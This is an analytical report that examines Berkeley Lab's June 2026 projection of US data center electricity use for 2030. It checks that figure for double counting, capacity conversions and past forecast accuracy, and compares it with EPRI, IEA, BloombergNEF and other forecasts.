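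Data centers use the same 649 TWh in every row, so their share is larger only where the national total is smaller. The country needs fewer new power plants in those rows, so a higher percentage here doesn't mean a heavier burden on the grid.

The published range of percentages is also slightly flawed because Smith and colleagues divide every scenario by the same US total, even though that total would be higher with 843 TWh of data center use than with 521 TWh. If all other US demand stayed at about 4,850 TWh, the range would be 9.7 to 14.8 percent.

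### Has some data center growth been counted twice?

Smith and colleagues say their figure of 24 percent growth in other demand holds only if NERC's total includes the same amount of data center use as their own projection. If utilities assumed more, the calculation counts the excess as other demand. The US total is then too high if data centers use 649 TWh, and the data center share of 11.8 percent is too low. If utilities assumed less, other demand must grow by more than 24 percent, and the share should be below 11.8 percent.

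Utilities appear to assume more data center growth than Berkeley Lab does. Wilson and colleagues find that utilities expect summer peak demand to grow by 166 GW from 2025 to 2030, with about 90 GW from data centers and 76 GW from all other customers. But subtracting Berkeley Lab's data centers from NERC's total implies that other customers' annual use grows by about 885 TWh over the same five years, which would raise their average demand by 101 GW. It seems more likely that data centers account for a good part of the 885 TWh than that other customers' average demand grows by so much more than their summer peak, though that could happen if most of their growth came at other times, for example from electric heating in winter.

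A rough estimate of the excess requires a load factor, a customer's average demand as a share of its own peak. Wilson and colleagues report that large data centers served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, had a load factor of 82 percent in 2024. At that load factor, 90 GW of new peak demand would use about 646 TWh a year. Berkeley Lab's Reference Case adds about 415 TWh from 2025 to 2030. Removing the 231 TWh excess lowers the US total to about 5,270 TWh and raises data centers' share to 12.3 percent.

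The excess could be larger, because Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume unrealistic load factors of up to 100 percent for large customers. If every utility assumed 100 percent, the excess would be about 373 TWh and the share 12.7 percent. On the other hand, the 90 GW includes some cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab counts as other demand. According to NERC, the Texas forecast also already reduces new data centers to about half the power they requested.

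Double counting alone could therefore move the share to somewhere between 12 and 13 percent. Slower growth among other customers would raise it further.

### A third of demand growth, or more than 40 percent?

Data centers add 457 TWh from 2024 to 2030 in the Reference Case, and other customers add 926 TWh. The 33 percent that Smith and colleagues report is the data center share of this 1,383 TWh increase.

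The caption in Marshall's article attributes its figure of more than 40 percent only to "researchers". The figure covers five years rather than six, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Berkeley Lab's figures for 2025 to 2030 give 32 percent.

Even so, the caption's figure may prove more accurate than 33 percent. With the double counting removed as above, data centers account for 39 to 45 percent of growth from 2025 to 2030. If other demand grew by only 1 percent a year, they would account for about two thirds of growth from 2024. NERC itself says that data centers account for most of the projected increase in North American demand over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with their accounting for only one third of US growth over six years.

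### Converting terawatt-hours to gigawatts

A data center's interconnection capacity is the maximum power it asks the grid to be able to supply, including power for cooling and a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate it for the whole country by dividing data centers' average power in 2030 by the share of their capacity that they are assumed to use:

*interconnection capacity = 74 GW ÷ 50% = 148 GW*

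The same calculation for 2024 gives 44 GW, so capacity grows by an average of 17.4 GW a year. The result depends heavily on the 50 percent figure.

| Average use of interconnection capacity | Capacity needed in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 185 |
| 50% | 148 |
| 60% | 123 |
| 70% | 106 |
| 80% | 93 |

The effect on new connections is even larger. If data centers used 50 percent of their capacity in 2024 and 70 percent in 2030, they would need about 62 GW of additional capacity instead of 104 GW.

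Converting power capacity to annual electricity use is just as sensitive to the share of capacity that sites are assumed to use. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that very large planned sites, if built, would use about 530 TWh a year at 50 percent of their power capacity and about 850 TWh at 80 percent.

### Why High Inference Energy needs no extra capacity

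The number of AI servers changes in three of Berkeley Lab's sensitivity scenarios. For these, Smith and colleagues scale interconnection capacity in proportion to electricity use, which gives about 132 GW for Consolidated Deployment, 135 GW for Low Accelerator Lifetime and 152 GW for High ASIC.

The High Inference Energy scenario has the same servers as the Reference Case, but they are busier and draw more power when idle. A site's grid connection has to cover the most the site might draw, which depends on the equipment installed. So connection capacity stays at 148 GW while average power rises from 74 to 89 GW, and data centers use an average of 60 percent of that capacity instead of 50 percent.

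Power plants would still have to generate another 133 TWh a year in this scenario, and they might face a higher peak. Vercellino and colleagues showed in a simulation that a lightly used inference facility can have idle servers even at its busiest. If those servers drew more power, the facility's actual peak would rise, even though its connection was already large enough.

Berkeley Lab's server figures provide a rough check on the 148 GW. The AI servers running in 2030 have a combined rated power of about 113 GW, or 128 GW with cooling and other overhead at a PUE of 1.136. That leaves 20 GW, but everything else in the country's data centers draws about 28 GW on average. So 148 GW is not enough for every server to reach its rated power at once.

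But if a working AI server draws 70 percent of its rated power, the figure Berkeley Lab uses, AI servers and their overhead need about 90 GW, which leaves 58 GW for everything else. The 148 GW total is therefore plausible if companies size their connections for realistic working loads. A total of 106 GW would leave only 16 GW, so it would be enough only if companies could count on many AI servers being idle at any given time.

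### How much of their connections do data centers use?

Smith and colleagues say that how much of their interconnection capacity data centers use is poorly documented, and cite a 2025 article by the energy researcher Tyler Norris. He argues that utilities and analysts often overestimate this share because they confuse it with load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Duke Energy, for example, told North Carolina regulators in 2024 that data centers run at a consistent load factor around the clock. A steady load can still be much smaller than the site's interconnection capacity. In Norris's example, a site has a load factor of 90 percent, but its peak demand is only 80 percent of its capacity, so it uses 72 percent of its capacity on average.

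By the same arithmetic, Dominion's 82 percent and Berkeley Lab's 50 percent can both be right if data centers' peak demand is about 61 percent of their interconnection capacity.

Confusing the two measures can cause large planning errors. A 500-megawatt data center would use 3.9 TWh a year at 90 percent of its capacity but only 2.2 TWh at 50 percent.

Norris gives several reasons for low use. Operators keep spare equipment so that a failure or repair doesn't interrupt service. They design electrical systems around chips' maximum power, which the chips seldom reach. User demand varies over the day. Companies also request more power than they initially need, to avoid another long application when they expand.

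These explanations are sensible, but they don't establish a number, and Norris stresses that published estimates vary widely. Some of the best evidence comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. Its *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) compares the power data centers requested with what they drew after opening. Sites due to open from 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8 percent of their request.

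ERCOT uses this figure to adjust a forecast of peak demand, so it most likely refers to the sites' peak use, not their yearly average, and probably doesn't directly confirm Berkeley Lab's 50 percent. With a load factor of 82 percent, the sites' average use would be only about 41 percent of the capacity they requested. At that rate, data centers would need about 181 GW of interconnection capacity in 2030.

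The Texas sites were also new, and operators were probably still installing servers at many of them. Their use should rise as they fill up. Nationally, too, a large part of the industry's capacity is in new, half-empty buildings as long as the industry is growing quickly. Berkeley Lab projects that growth will slow after 2028, which should raise average use somewhat.

Companies have a strong reason to raise it themselves. *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a Google-funded study by Camus, Princeton and encoord, reports that a grid connection takes three to seven years, while building the data center takes 18 to 24 months. A company waiting that long for more power will try to run more servers on the connection it has. Smith and colleagues mention efforts across the industry to do this through better power system design and demand management.

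Fifty percent is therefore a reasonable assumption for today, though the evidence is limited. For 2030, it seems more likely to be too low than too high. If it is too low, 148 GW is an overestimate for the same electricity use.

### Why 148 GW of connections doesn't mean 148 GW of power plants

Power plants have to meet customers' combined demand, not the sum of what each customer is allowed to draw. With an average demand of 74 GW and a load factor of 82 percent, data centers' demand in 2030 would peak at about 90 GW, or slightly less if individual data centers peaked at different times.

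Grid planners also want a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. For New York, for example, NERC uses a target of 15 percent above peak demand. The same target applied nationally would mean about 104 GW of dependable capacity for data centers, still well below 148 GW. This figure covers all data centers, including those that existing plants already serve.

The generating capacity needed also depends on the type of power plant. North America's wind farms can produce about 199 GW in ideal conditions, but NERC counts on only about 37 GW from them at peak demand. A region that relied mainly on wind and solar power for its data centers might have to build more than 148 GW of generators to supply 148 GW of connections.

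Existing power plants could serve some of the new demand, because they have spare capacity for most of the year. Wilson and colleagues put average US demand at about 60 percent of the peak. A data center could rely more on this spare capacity if it cut its use during the few hours when the grid is most strained. Norris has studied this possibility separately.

Connection requests are an even worse guide to the number of plants needed, since many projects never go ahead. ERCOT (2026) reports that forecasts from Texas utilities add up to a peak of about 368 GW in 2032. That total covers all customers in one state, yet it is about two and a half times Berkeley Lab's figure for every data center in the country. ERCOT has proposed lowering the Texas total, and one option would base the adjustment on how many past computing projects began drawing power.

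### Data centers that generate their own electricity

A growing number of developers plan to build their own power plants. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that only 9 percent of planned data centers include on-site generation, but that these account for a third of planned capacity. The developers of one campus in Pennsylvania plan to build about 4.5 GW of gas generation.

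Berkeley Lab calculated its 148 GW figure as if every data center were connected to the grid. If off-grid sites used a tenth of the 649 TWh, the other sites would need about 133 GW of interconnection capacity. The country might not need fewer power plants, though, because an off-grid site can't draw on the grid when a generator fails and has to build its own spare capacity.

Other sites will have both a grid connection and their own generators. Brooks and colleagues point out that these sites could run on their generators when the grid is most strained, which would reduce the peak demand that other plants have to meet. Their annual electricity use would stay about the same, so they would still count in full toward the 649 TWh.

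Electricity that data centers generate for themselves hardly affects the percentage. Utilities' forecasts probably leave it out when the data center has no grid connection, so NERC's total may be slightly too low. If this off-grid electricity came to 65 TWh in 2030, including it would lower data centers' share from 11.8 to 11.7 percent.

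## How well have earlier estimates held up?

Berkeley Lab published national estimates of data center electricity use in 2016, 2024 and 2026. Each time, it recalculated use in past years and projected future use, and some of the estimates changed a lot.

| Year | Earlier figure (TWh) | Later figure (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 70 (2016 report) | 58 (2024 Report) |
| 2020 | 73 (2016 report) | between 76 and about 106 (2024 Report) |
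| 2023 | 176 (2024 Report) | about 168 (June 2026 report) |
| 2028 | 325 to 580 (2024 Report) | 464 (June 2026 report) |

The later figures for 2020 and 2023 follow from published growth rates, so they are approximate.

### The 2016 report expected almost no growth

Berkeley Lab's 2016 report estimated that data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, or 1.8 percent of US electricity. Growth seemed to be ending, as use had risen by nearly 90 percent from 2000 to 2005, 24 percent from 2005 to 2010 and only 4 percent from 2010 to 2014. The report projected another 4 percent increase by 2020, to 73 TWh.

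They had good reasons. Server shipments had grown by 15 percent a year in the early 2000s but by only 3 percent a year after 2010. Nearly all of that later growth went to hyperscale facilities, which kept their servers busier and so needed fewer of them. The power draw of a typical server had been flat since 2005, and storage, networking and cooling were all becoming more efficient. Berkeley Lab (2016) estimated that data centers would have used about 620 TWh more over the decade if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level. That averages 62 TWh a year, nearly as much as the whole industry was using.

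The plateau ended soon after the report came out. Shehabi and colleagues found that use held steady at about 60 TWh until 2016, started to rise in 2017 and reached 76 TWh in 2018, which already exceeded the 2016 projection for 2020. Use grew by an average of 18 percent a year from 2018 to 2023. If it had grown by exactly 18 percent each year, it would have been about 106 TWh in 2020, 45 percent above the projection. The true gap was probably smaller, because growth sped up over that period.

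The 2016 report's other scenarios all assumed more efficiency than the central one, and in the lowest, use fell to about 40 TWh by 2020. So the outcome was above the entire projected range.

### Why efficiency stopped offsetting growth

Shehabi and colleagues mainly blame AI, which none of the 2016 scenarios anticipated. AI servers used only about 2 percent of server energy when the 2016 report came out, according to Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says*.

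Conventional computing grew too. Smith and colleagues count 16.3 million servers in use in 2018, almost all of them conventional. By 2024 there were 26.7 million servers without accelerators, 64 percent more. Some of this increase comes from companies keeping servers longer. In the model, the life of a conventional server rises from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 years in 2023, which would eventually add 30 percent to the stock even if purchases stayed constant.

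By 2023, there was also less energy left to save. Moving servers out of inefficient buildings saves energy only once, and most companies had already done it. Companies' own data centers used more than 60 percent of server energy in 2014 but only about 10 percent in 2023. Over the same period, cooling and other infrastructure fell from 40 to 30 percent of all data center electricity. Even eliminating that 30 percent, which is impossible, would offset less than two years of growth at the rates Berkeley Lab now projects.

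### How the June 2026 report revised the 2024 Report

Congress asked for a new estimate in the Energy Act of 2020, and Berkeley Lab published it in December 2024, eight years after the last one. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity. They projected that use would reach 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12.0 percent.

Smith and colleagues now put 2024 use at 192 TWh, at the low end of the range in the 2024 Report. The miss is small, but 2024 was almost over when that report came out. They also slightly lowered their estimates for earlier years. Their growth rate of 14 percent for 2024 implies about 168 TWh in 2023, between 4 and 5 percent less than before. The main reasons are that companies received fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than the older market data indicated, and that the researchers now assume inference servers draw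 less power.

The projection for 2028 hardly changed. Smith and colleagues project 464 TWh, close to the old range's midpoint of 452 TWh. They describe it as in the middle of that range in one passage, but elsewhere they place their trajectory "towards its upper bound", which overstates the difference. The headline percentages can also make the change look larger than it is. The old range of 6.7 to 12.0 percent was for 2028 and the new one of 9.5 to 15.3 percent is for 2030, so much of the apparent increase is two more years of growth.

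Because the starting point is lower and the 2028 figure is unchanged, use must now grow faster to reach that figure, by about 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2028. Growth of 21 percent a year would have been enough to get from the old 2023 figure to the midpoint of the old range. If use kept growing at its 2024 rate of 14 percent, it would reach only 324 TWh in 2028, almost exactly the bottom of the old range.

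### Why fewer chips didn't lower the projection

Smith and colleagues changed many other inputs besides the number of GPUs.

| Change since the 2024 Report | Effect on projected use |
|---|---|
| Fewer GPUs | Lower |
| Inference utilization of 20% by 2030, not 40% | Lower |
| Training takes a falling share of AI power, not a rising one | Lower |
| AI servers last 5 years, not up to 5.7 | Lower |
| Newer chips draw more power each | Higher |
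| The accelerator data now include ASICs | Higher |
| Shipments of all servers in 2028 are 20% higher | Higher |

The forecast now includes fewer GPUs partly because each one is larger and uses more power, so the cut reduces projected electricity use by much less than the number of GPUs alone would suggest.

The addition of ASICs may matter just as much. The chip data behind the 2024 Report covered only GPUs, so any server with Google's or Amazon's own chips would have counted as a conventional server. ASIC servers and their cooling use about 100 TWh in the 2030 Reference Case. If their share of electricity is the same in 2028, counting them as conventional servers again would lower the 2028 projection from 464 TWh to about 400 TWh, in the lower third of the old range. The projection therefore probably did fall on a like-for-like basis.

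Shehabi and colleagues assumed that training would overtake inference by 2028 and use 50 to 53 percent of AI servers' electricity. Smith and colleagues instead assume its share will fall to about 20 percent of AI server power by 2030.

The close match for 2028 is only weak evidence that the 2024 Report was right, because the report reached a similar total from quite different assumptions. The large upward and downward revisions largely cancelled out this time, but future revisions may not offset each other as closely.

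### Past use is also an estimate

Berkeley Lab estimates past electricity use with the same kind of model it uses for projections. Its estimate for 2014 fell by 17 percent between the 2016 and 2024 reports, without any new meter readings. Shehabi and colleagues had learned that companies bought slightly fewer servers than the old data indicated and kept more of them in small data centers, where servers did less work. They also lowered their estimates of the largest servers' power draw and of the average PUE.

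Other organizations' estimates for past years are similar. Smith and colleagues report that estimates from EPRI, Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and others rise from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to 150–200 TWh in 2023. This agreement is reassuring about the general level, but the 50 TWh spread in 2023 is larger than a year's growth at the time.

A Harvard-led study from November 2026 instead estimates electricity use site by site. It puts the use of 403 US data centers at roughly 82 TWh a year, an average of about 23 megawatts each (*Fortune*, *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use*, 2026). The study covers hyperscale facilities, whose operators are "loath to disclose" how much electricity each one uses (Aldern, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, 2026).

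The 82 TWh is about 43 percent of Berkeley Lab's total for 2024. That share seems plausible, since colocation companies and smaller sites would account for the rest, but the comparison can't confirm the total. Counting sites from satellite images or building permits can't confirm it either, because that measures capacity rather than electricity use.

### The government's data center surveys

The US government has no complete measurements either, though EIA is now trying to collect them. EIA started cautiously, perhaps because an earlier survey had failed. In February 2024, it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners. An industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, and Utility Dive reports that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data.

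For data centers, EIA chose voluntary pilot studies instead. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Kearney of Reuters that the agency would build a "patchwork quilt" of information before starting a main survey. EIA told Senator Warren in an April letter that it wanted the first responses by May 2026 and expected to finish both rounds of pilots by September 30. Abbey wrote that the results would not be official statistics, though EIA could publish research based on them. At the end of November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results.

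EIA proposed the main survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. It would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents. They would report once a year, and EIA would publish only combined figures. Abbey's letter described plans for a mandatory survey, but Voltgrid News notes that the proposal doesn't specify whether companies would have to respond. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

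The survey would run in 2027 and ask about 2026, so its first results should test Berkeley Lab's projection of roughly 302 TWh for that year. It would miss server closets and other small sites, which the model includes, but these use little of the total electricity.

Utilities may also have to report on computing sites. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires EIA to add these sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the power industry. Utilities already meter these customers, so their reports could be a better source than data center companies' own.

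### Did use grow by 22 percent in 2025?

Berkeley Lab's growth rate of 22 percent for 2025 means an increase of about 42 TWh. The best check is the IEA estimate, reported in *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use*, that US demand rose by 2 percent in 2025 and that data centers accounted for around half of the increase. Two percent of 4,100 TWh is 82 TWh, and half of that is 41 TWh, or 21 percent growth in data center electricity use.

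If "around half" means between 45 and 55 percent, data center use grew by about 19 to 24 percent. Like Berkeley Lab, the IEA models data center use from server shipments, so its estimates could contain some of the same errors.

The IEA estimates that electricity use by data centers worldwide grew by 17 percent in 2025, in line with its own projection, and that use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent. A US rate above the world average makes sense because most spending on AI equipment is in the United States. 451 Research's estimate that grid power for US data centers grew by 25 percent also supports a US rate in the low twenties.

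National electricity sales alone can't show how well the earlier estimates held up. US demand grew by 2.8 percent, or roughly 112 TWh, in 2024 and by less in 2025, even though the annual increase from data centers rose from about 24 to 42 TWh in Berkeley Lab's figures. Changes in other electricity use were large enough to hide this acceleration. For instance, a cold winter affected demand in 2025.

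State figures are more useful where data centers are a large part of demand, because a surge or slump in their electricity use would be hard to miss in the sales data. In Oregon, data centers went from about 3 percent of electricity use to about 23 percent in a decade, and *Fortune*'s article attributes 96 percent of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020 to them.

### Is 29 percent in 2026 plausible?

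There is less evidence for 2026, and it is somewhat less favorable. Berkeley Lab projects an increase of about 68 TWh. In September, EIA expected US electricity use to rise by 2 percent in 2026 and again in 2027, because of data centers and manufacturing (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*).

Growth of 2 percent in total US electricity use is about 84 TWh. If data centers add 68 TWh of that, all other customers together add only 16 TWh, a growth rate of 0.4 percent. That is possible, but low for a year in which EIA names manufacturing as a main source of growth. If other customers' use instead rose by 1 percent, as it did in 2025, data centers would add about 44 TWh and grow by 19 percent.

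Rounding makes this test very rough. An increase that EIA rounds to 2 percent could be from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, which would put data center growth between 10 and 28 percent. The 29 percent is just above that range. AI server shipments have grown strongly in 2026, so if data center use is growing more slowly than Berkeley Lab projected, the most likely reason is that some servers do not yet have power.

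The outlook casts more doubt on the 11.8 percent share than on the 649 TWh, because the share depends on total US use reaching about 5,500 TWh in 2030. After two years of 2 percent growth, total use would be about 4,370 TWh in 2027, and it would then have to grow by 8 percent a year to reach that level.

### Have forecasts usually been too high?

The record supports skeptics of large projections, at least up to 2016. Data center electricity use nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005. At that pace, it would have reached about 172 TWh in 2014, two and a half times what Berkeley Lab estimated in its 2016 report and three times its current estimate. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2016 report, titled his blog post about the unexpected slowdown *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*.

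More recently, the 2024 Report overestimated electricity use in 2023 and 2024, partly because the older data on GPU shipments were too high for both years. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures to weed out speculative projects. The spread of these measures suggests that utilities and regulators doubt many of the connection requests they receive. This weakens forecasts based on such requests more than it weakens Berkeley Lab's count of servers.

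A better argument for the skeptics is that AI operators can still save electricity by giving each server more work, which was one of the main sources of savings in the 2010s. Berkeley Lab puts utilization at 20 percent for inference servers in 2030, far below its 50 percent for conventional servers in hyperscale facilities. Under its power formula, an inference server at 50 percent would do 2.5 times as much work with 1.5 times the electricity, which is 40 percent less electricity per task. Companies short of power have a strong reason to try this, but so far they have also kept buying more servers.

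Earlier estimates have a mixed record. The 2016 report was much too low for 2020, the 2024 Report was slightly too high for 2024, and IEA's projection for worldwide growth in 2025 was about right. People responding to the skeptics usually point out that forecasters have recently had to raise their numbers, as BloombergNEF did in December 2025 and again in July 2026. Those revisions are relevant, but they are weaker evidence than actual outcomes because forecasters can all become too optimistic together.

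The 2016 report made much the same error that skeptics warn about, but in the opposite direction. After several years of flat use, it projected several more. Like the 2016 report, the June 2026 projection assumes that current trends will continue and runs six years past its last historical year. If it is wrong by as much as 45 percent, the largest likely error in the 2016 projection, use in 2030 could be from about 450 to 940 TWh. One past error is only a rough guide to the size of the next, but that range is considerably wider than Berkeley Lab's 521 to 843 TWh.

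## How does the projection compare with other forecasts?

Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh is on the high side of current forecasts for 2030, but several forecasts are higher. Smith and colleagues place it in the upper middle of the industry estimates they collected, close to a 2024 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey.

Forecasters disagree partly because they count different things. Berkeley Lab and the IEA count computing equipment. EPRI and BloombergNEF count data centers that companies are building or have announced. Utilities count customers who have asked them for power.

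### Servers, buildings and requests for power

Forecasts based on server shipments tend to overestimate electricity use when power is scarce, because they count servers waiting in warehouses as running. They also give little information about where the electricity will be used.

Counting projects shows where the growth will be. But a developer can announce a data center long before securing land, power or a tenant, so the forecaster has to guess how many projects will fail. For dates far in the future, the count can instead be too low, because companies haven't yet announced many of the buildings they will open.

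Utilities' forecasts are the most prone to double counting. A developer can ask several utilities to serve the same project and then build wherever it can get power first. If each utility includes the project in its forecast, the national total contains it several times.

IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that large customers in Texas, about three quarters of them data centers, had requested 63 GW of power by December 2024. Requests reached 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand ever recorded in the state is 85 GW.

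Utilities discount such requests, but by differing amounts. They expect data centers to add 90 GW to peak demand by 2030, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), which warns that the growth forecast could be too high or too low. Utilities have also revised their forecasts quickly. A February 2024 survey of those forecasts, described by S&P Global (2026), put data center use at nearly 400 TWh by 2035. Berkeley Lab now projects more than that for 2028.

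### EPRI's range of 9 to 17 percent

In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (February 2026), Wilson, Blanford and colleagues projected that data centers would use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030. They grouped data center projects by stage and assumed that a certain share of each group would be operating by then. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists the shares.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
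|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | – | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI's projections for 2030 range from roughly 380 to 790 terawatt-hours. EPRI says its projections are about 60 percent higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because companies announced or started so many projects in the preceding 18 months. Its highest projection for data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 has nearly doubled from 9 percent in the 2024 study, and 9 percent is now the Low scenario.

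The design lets readers adjust EPRI's projection to match their own expectations. Someone who expects half of the projects in advanced planning to open, for example, can choose a figure between Low and Medium. The completion rates are judgments, and Thomas Wilson, the study's first author, stressed this uncertainty in an interview for *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026). The same article cites a finding by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may open late or never.

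EPRI's percentages aren't directly comparable with Berkeley Lab's 11.8 percent because the two use different totals for US electricity consumption. EPRI's percentages imply a total of about 4,200 TWh in the Low scenario and 4,650 TWh in the High one, while Berkeley Lab uses NERC's total of about 5,500 TWh. With a total like EPRI's, Berkeley Lab's Reference Case of 649 TWh would be a little over 14 percent. The Reference Case is about 13 percent higher than EPRI's Medium scenario, which works out at roughly 575 TWh. The gap would be larger if EPRI excluded cryptocurrency mining, as Berkeley Lab does.

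EPRI has also published two ranges in gigawatts for the same scenarios. *Powering Intelligence* gives 56 to 132 GW of "nominal IT capacity" in 2030, meaning the computing load that facilities have room for. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, a slide presentation (Scott 2026), gives 45 to 94 GW. A constant draw of 45 to 94 GW would use 394 to 823 TWh a year, close to EPRI's range in terawatt-hours, so Scott's figures are evidently for average power draw.

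EPRI's projection depends on data centers using more of their capacity. Dividing EPRI's electricity-use figures by nominal capacity gives average use of somewhere between 46 and 63 percent in 2024, and 68 to 77 percent in the 2030 scenarios. If average use stayed at 55 percent, the same data centers would use only about 270 to 640 TWh in 2030.

### What do BloombergNEF's gigawatts measure?

In July 2026, BloombergNEF forecast 194 GW of US data center capacity by 2035, 83 percent above its December forecast. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) describes the figure as installed capacity, the most that data centers could draw, not their average use, although the headline of James's article calls it "usage".

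The headline also says that data centers will use 20 percent of US power in 2035. A constant 194 GW would come to 1,700 TWh a year, about 40 percent of all the electricity the country used in 2025. The 194 GW and 20 percent figures could both describe average use only if US consumption doubled between 2025 and 2035.

BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW of data center capacity in 2030, 52 percent more than it forecast in December. Converting this to terawatt-hours requires an assumption about how much of their capacity data centers use. Utility Dive reports that installed capacity was about 47 GW at the end of 2025, and Berkeley Lab estimates that average draw that year was about 27 GW, or 57 percent of capacity. At that share, 118 GW would mean about 590 TWh in 2030. At 50 percent it would be 517 TWh, and at 70 percent 724 TWh. The BloombergNEF and Berkeley Lab forecasts for 2030 are therefore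 fairly close.

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 looks much less certain. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) reports that the December forecast of 106 GW was already 36 percent above the April 2025 forecast. BloombergNEF raised it again mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. More than 70 projects in its database are now about 1 GW or larger, and some are as large as 10 GW.

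Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest projects, with a combined 87 GW. BloombergNEF also finds that developers other than Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta take 8.4 years on average to plan and build a site. At that pace, a project they start in mid-2026 would open in late 2034. BloombergNEF still expects these developers to own 138 GW of the capacity in 2035.

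BloombergNEF also counted equipment, using a forecast of AI chip sales. It found that US data centers would need 42 GW more capacity in 2030 than it expects developers to build, and 63 GW more in 2033. It treats this scenario as an upper bound and suggests that the gap could close if companies replaced old chips sooner, installed more of them abroad, bought fewer, or built data centers faster than ever before. Of these, only faster construction would allow all the forecast chips to run in the United States. Berkeley Lab's method also starts from chip forecasts and assumes that power will be available, so its projection may be too high if power falls short.

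### Why is the IEA's figure a third lower?

The IEA uses a method much like Berkeley Lab's but gets a very different result. In April 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* projected that US data center electricity use would grow by about 240 TWh, or 130 percent, from 2024 to 2030. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* gives the IEA's 2030 total as 425 TWh, which Smith and colleagues round to 430.

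The IEA and Berkeley Lab projections start from nearly the same level. The IEA's growth figures imply about 185 TWh in 2024, compared with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. Almost all of the gap between their 2030 projections comes from Berkeley Lab's larger projected growth, 457 TWh from 2024 to 2030.

Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about server and accelerator shipments, and note that the IEA published its projection in early 2025. Newer data probably explains some of the difference. But when the IEA repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer shipment data from Omdia, its projection of worldwide data center electricity use in 2030 hardly changed, rising from 945 TWh to 950 TWh.

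Berkeley Lab's AI figures for the US alone are higher than the IEA's for the whole world. In the central case of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, companies worldwide add about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that US data centers buy an average of 23 GW of AI servers a year, measured by rated power, from 2026 to 2030. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers worldwide to use about 465 TWh in 2030. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, US AI servers and their cooling use about 475 TWh that year.

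These categories don't match exactly. Some AI servers are in data centers that the IEA doesn't classify as AI-focused, and the IEA's 20 GW figure may not refer to rated power. Even so, both projections could be right only if almost all of the world's AI computing took place in the United States. Berkeley Lab must be assuming many more AI servers, or more electricity per server, than the IEA is.

Some of the difference is intentional, because the IEA's central case allows for bottlenecks in energy and chip supply, while Berkeley Lab uses IDC's shipment forecast unchanged. Berkeley Lab also counts every ASIC as American, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

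The IEA's 2026 outlook for the United States is close to its earlier one. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that total US demand will rise by nearly 2 percent a year, with data centers responsible for around half of the increase. Demand would grow from 4,200 TWh in 2025 by a little over 400 TWh by 2030, with data centers accounting for somewhat more than 200 TWh of the growth. Data center use would therefore rise from roughly 225 TWh in 2025 to about 440 TWh in 2030, still a third below Berkeley Lab's figure.

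The newest forecast, from November 19, 2026, is also from the IEA. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026), data centers worldwide could use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 in the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects governments' existing and declared policies. That is 50 TWh more than in *Key Questions*. If US data centers used all of the extra 50 TWh, their total would be about 490 TWh.

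### The forecasts side by side

In S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*, 451 Research projects that US data centers will use 728 TWh of electricity in 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) puts data centers' electricity use at 10 percent of US generation in its baseline and 14 percent in a faster-growth scenario.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Scope | Unit | 2030 value |
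|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Equipment shipments | US | TWh used | 649 (521–843) |
| IEA | April 2025 | Equipment shipments | US | TWh used | about 425 |
| IEA | 2026 | Equipment shipments | US | TWh used | about 440, from growth rates |
| EPRI | February 2026 | Projects | US, with crypto mining | TWh used | 380–790 |
| S&P Global | 2026 edition | Data on facilities | US | TWh used | 728 |
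| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | Projects | US | GW of installed capacity | 118 |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | Utilities' forecasts | US | GW added to peak demand from 2025 | about 90 |
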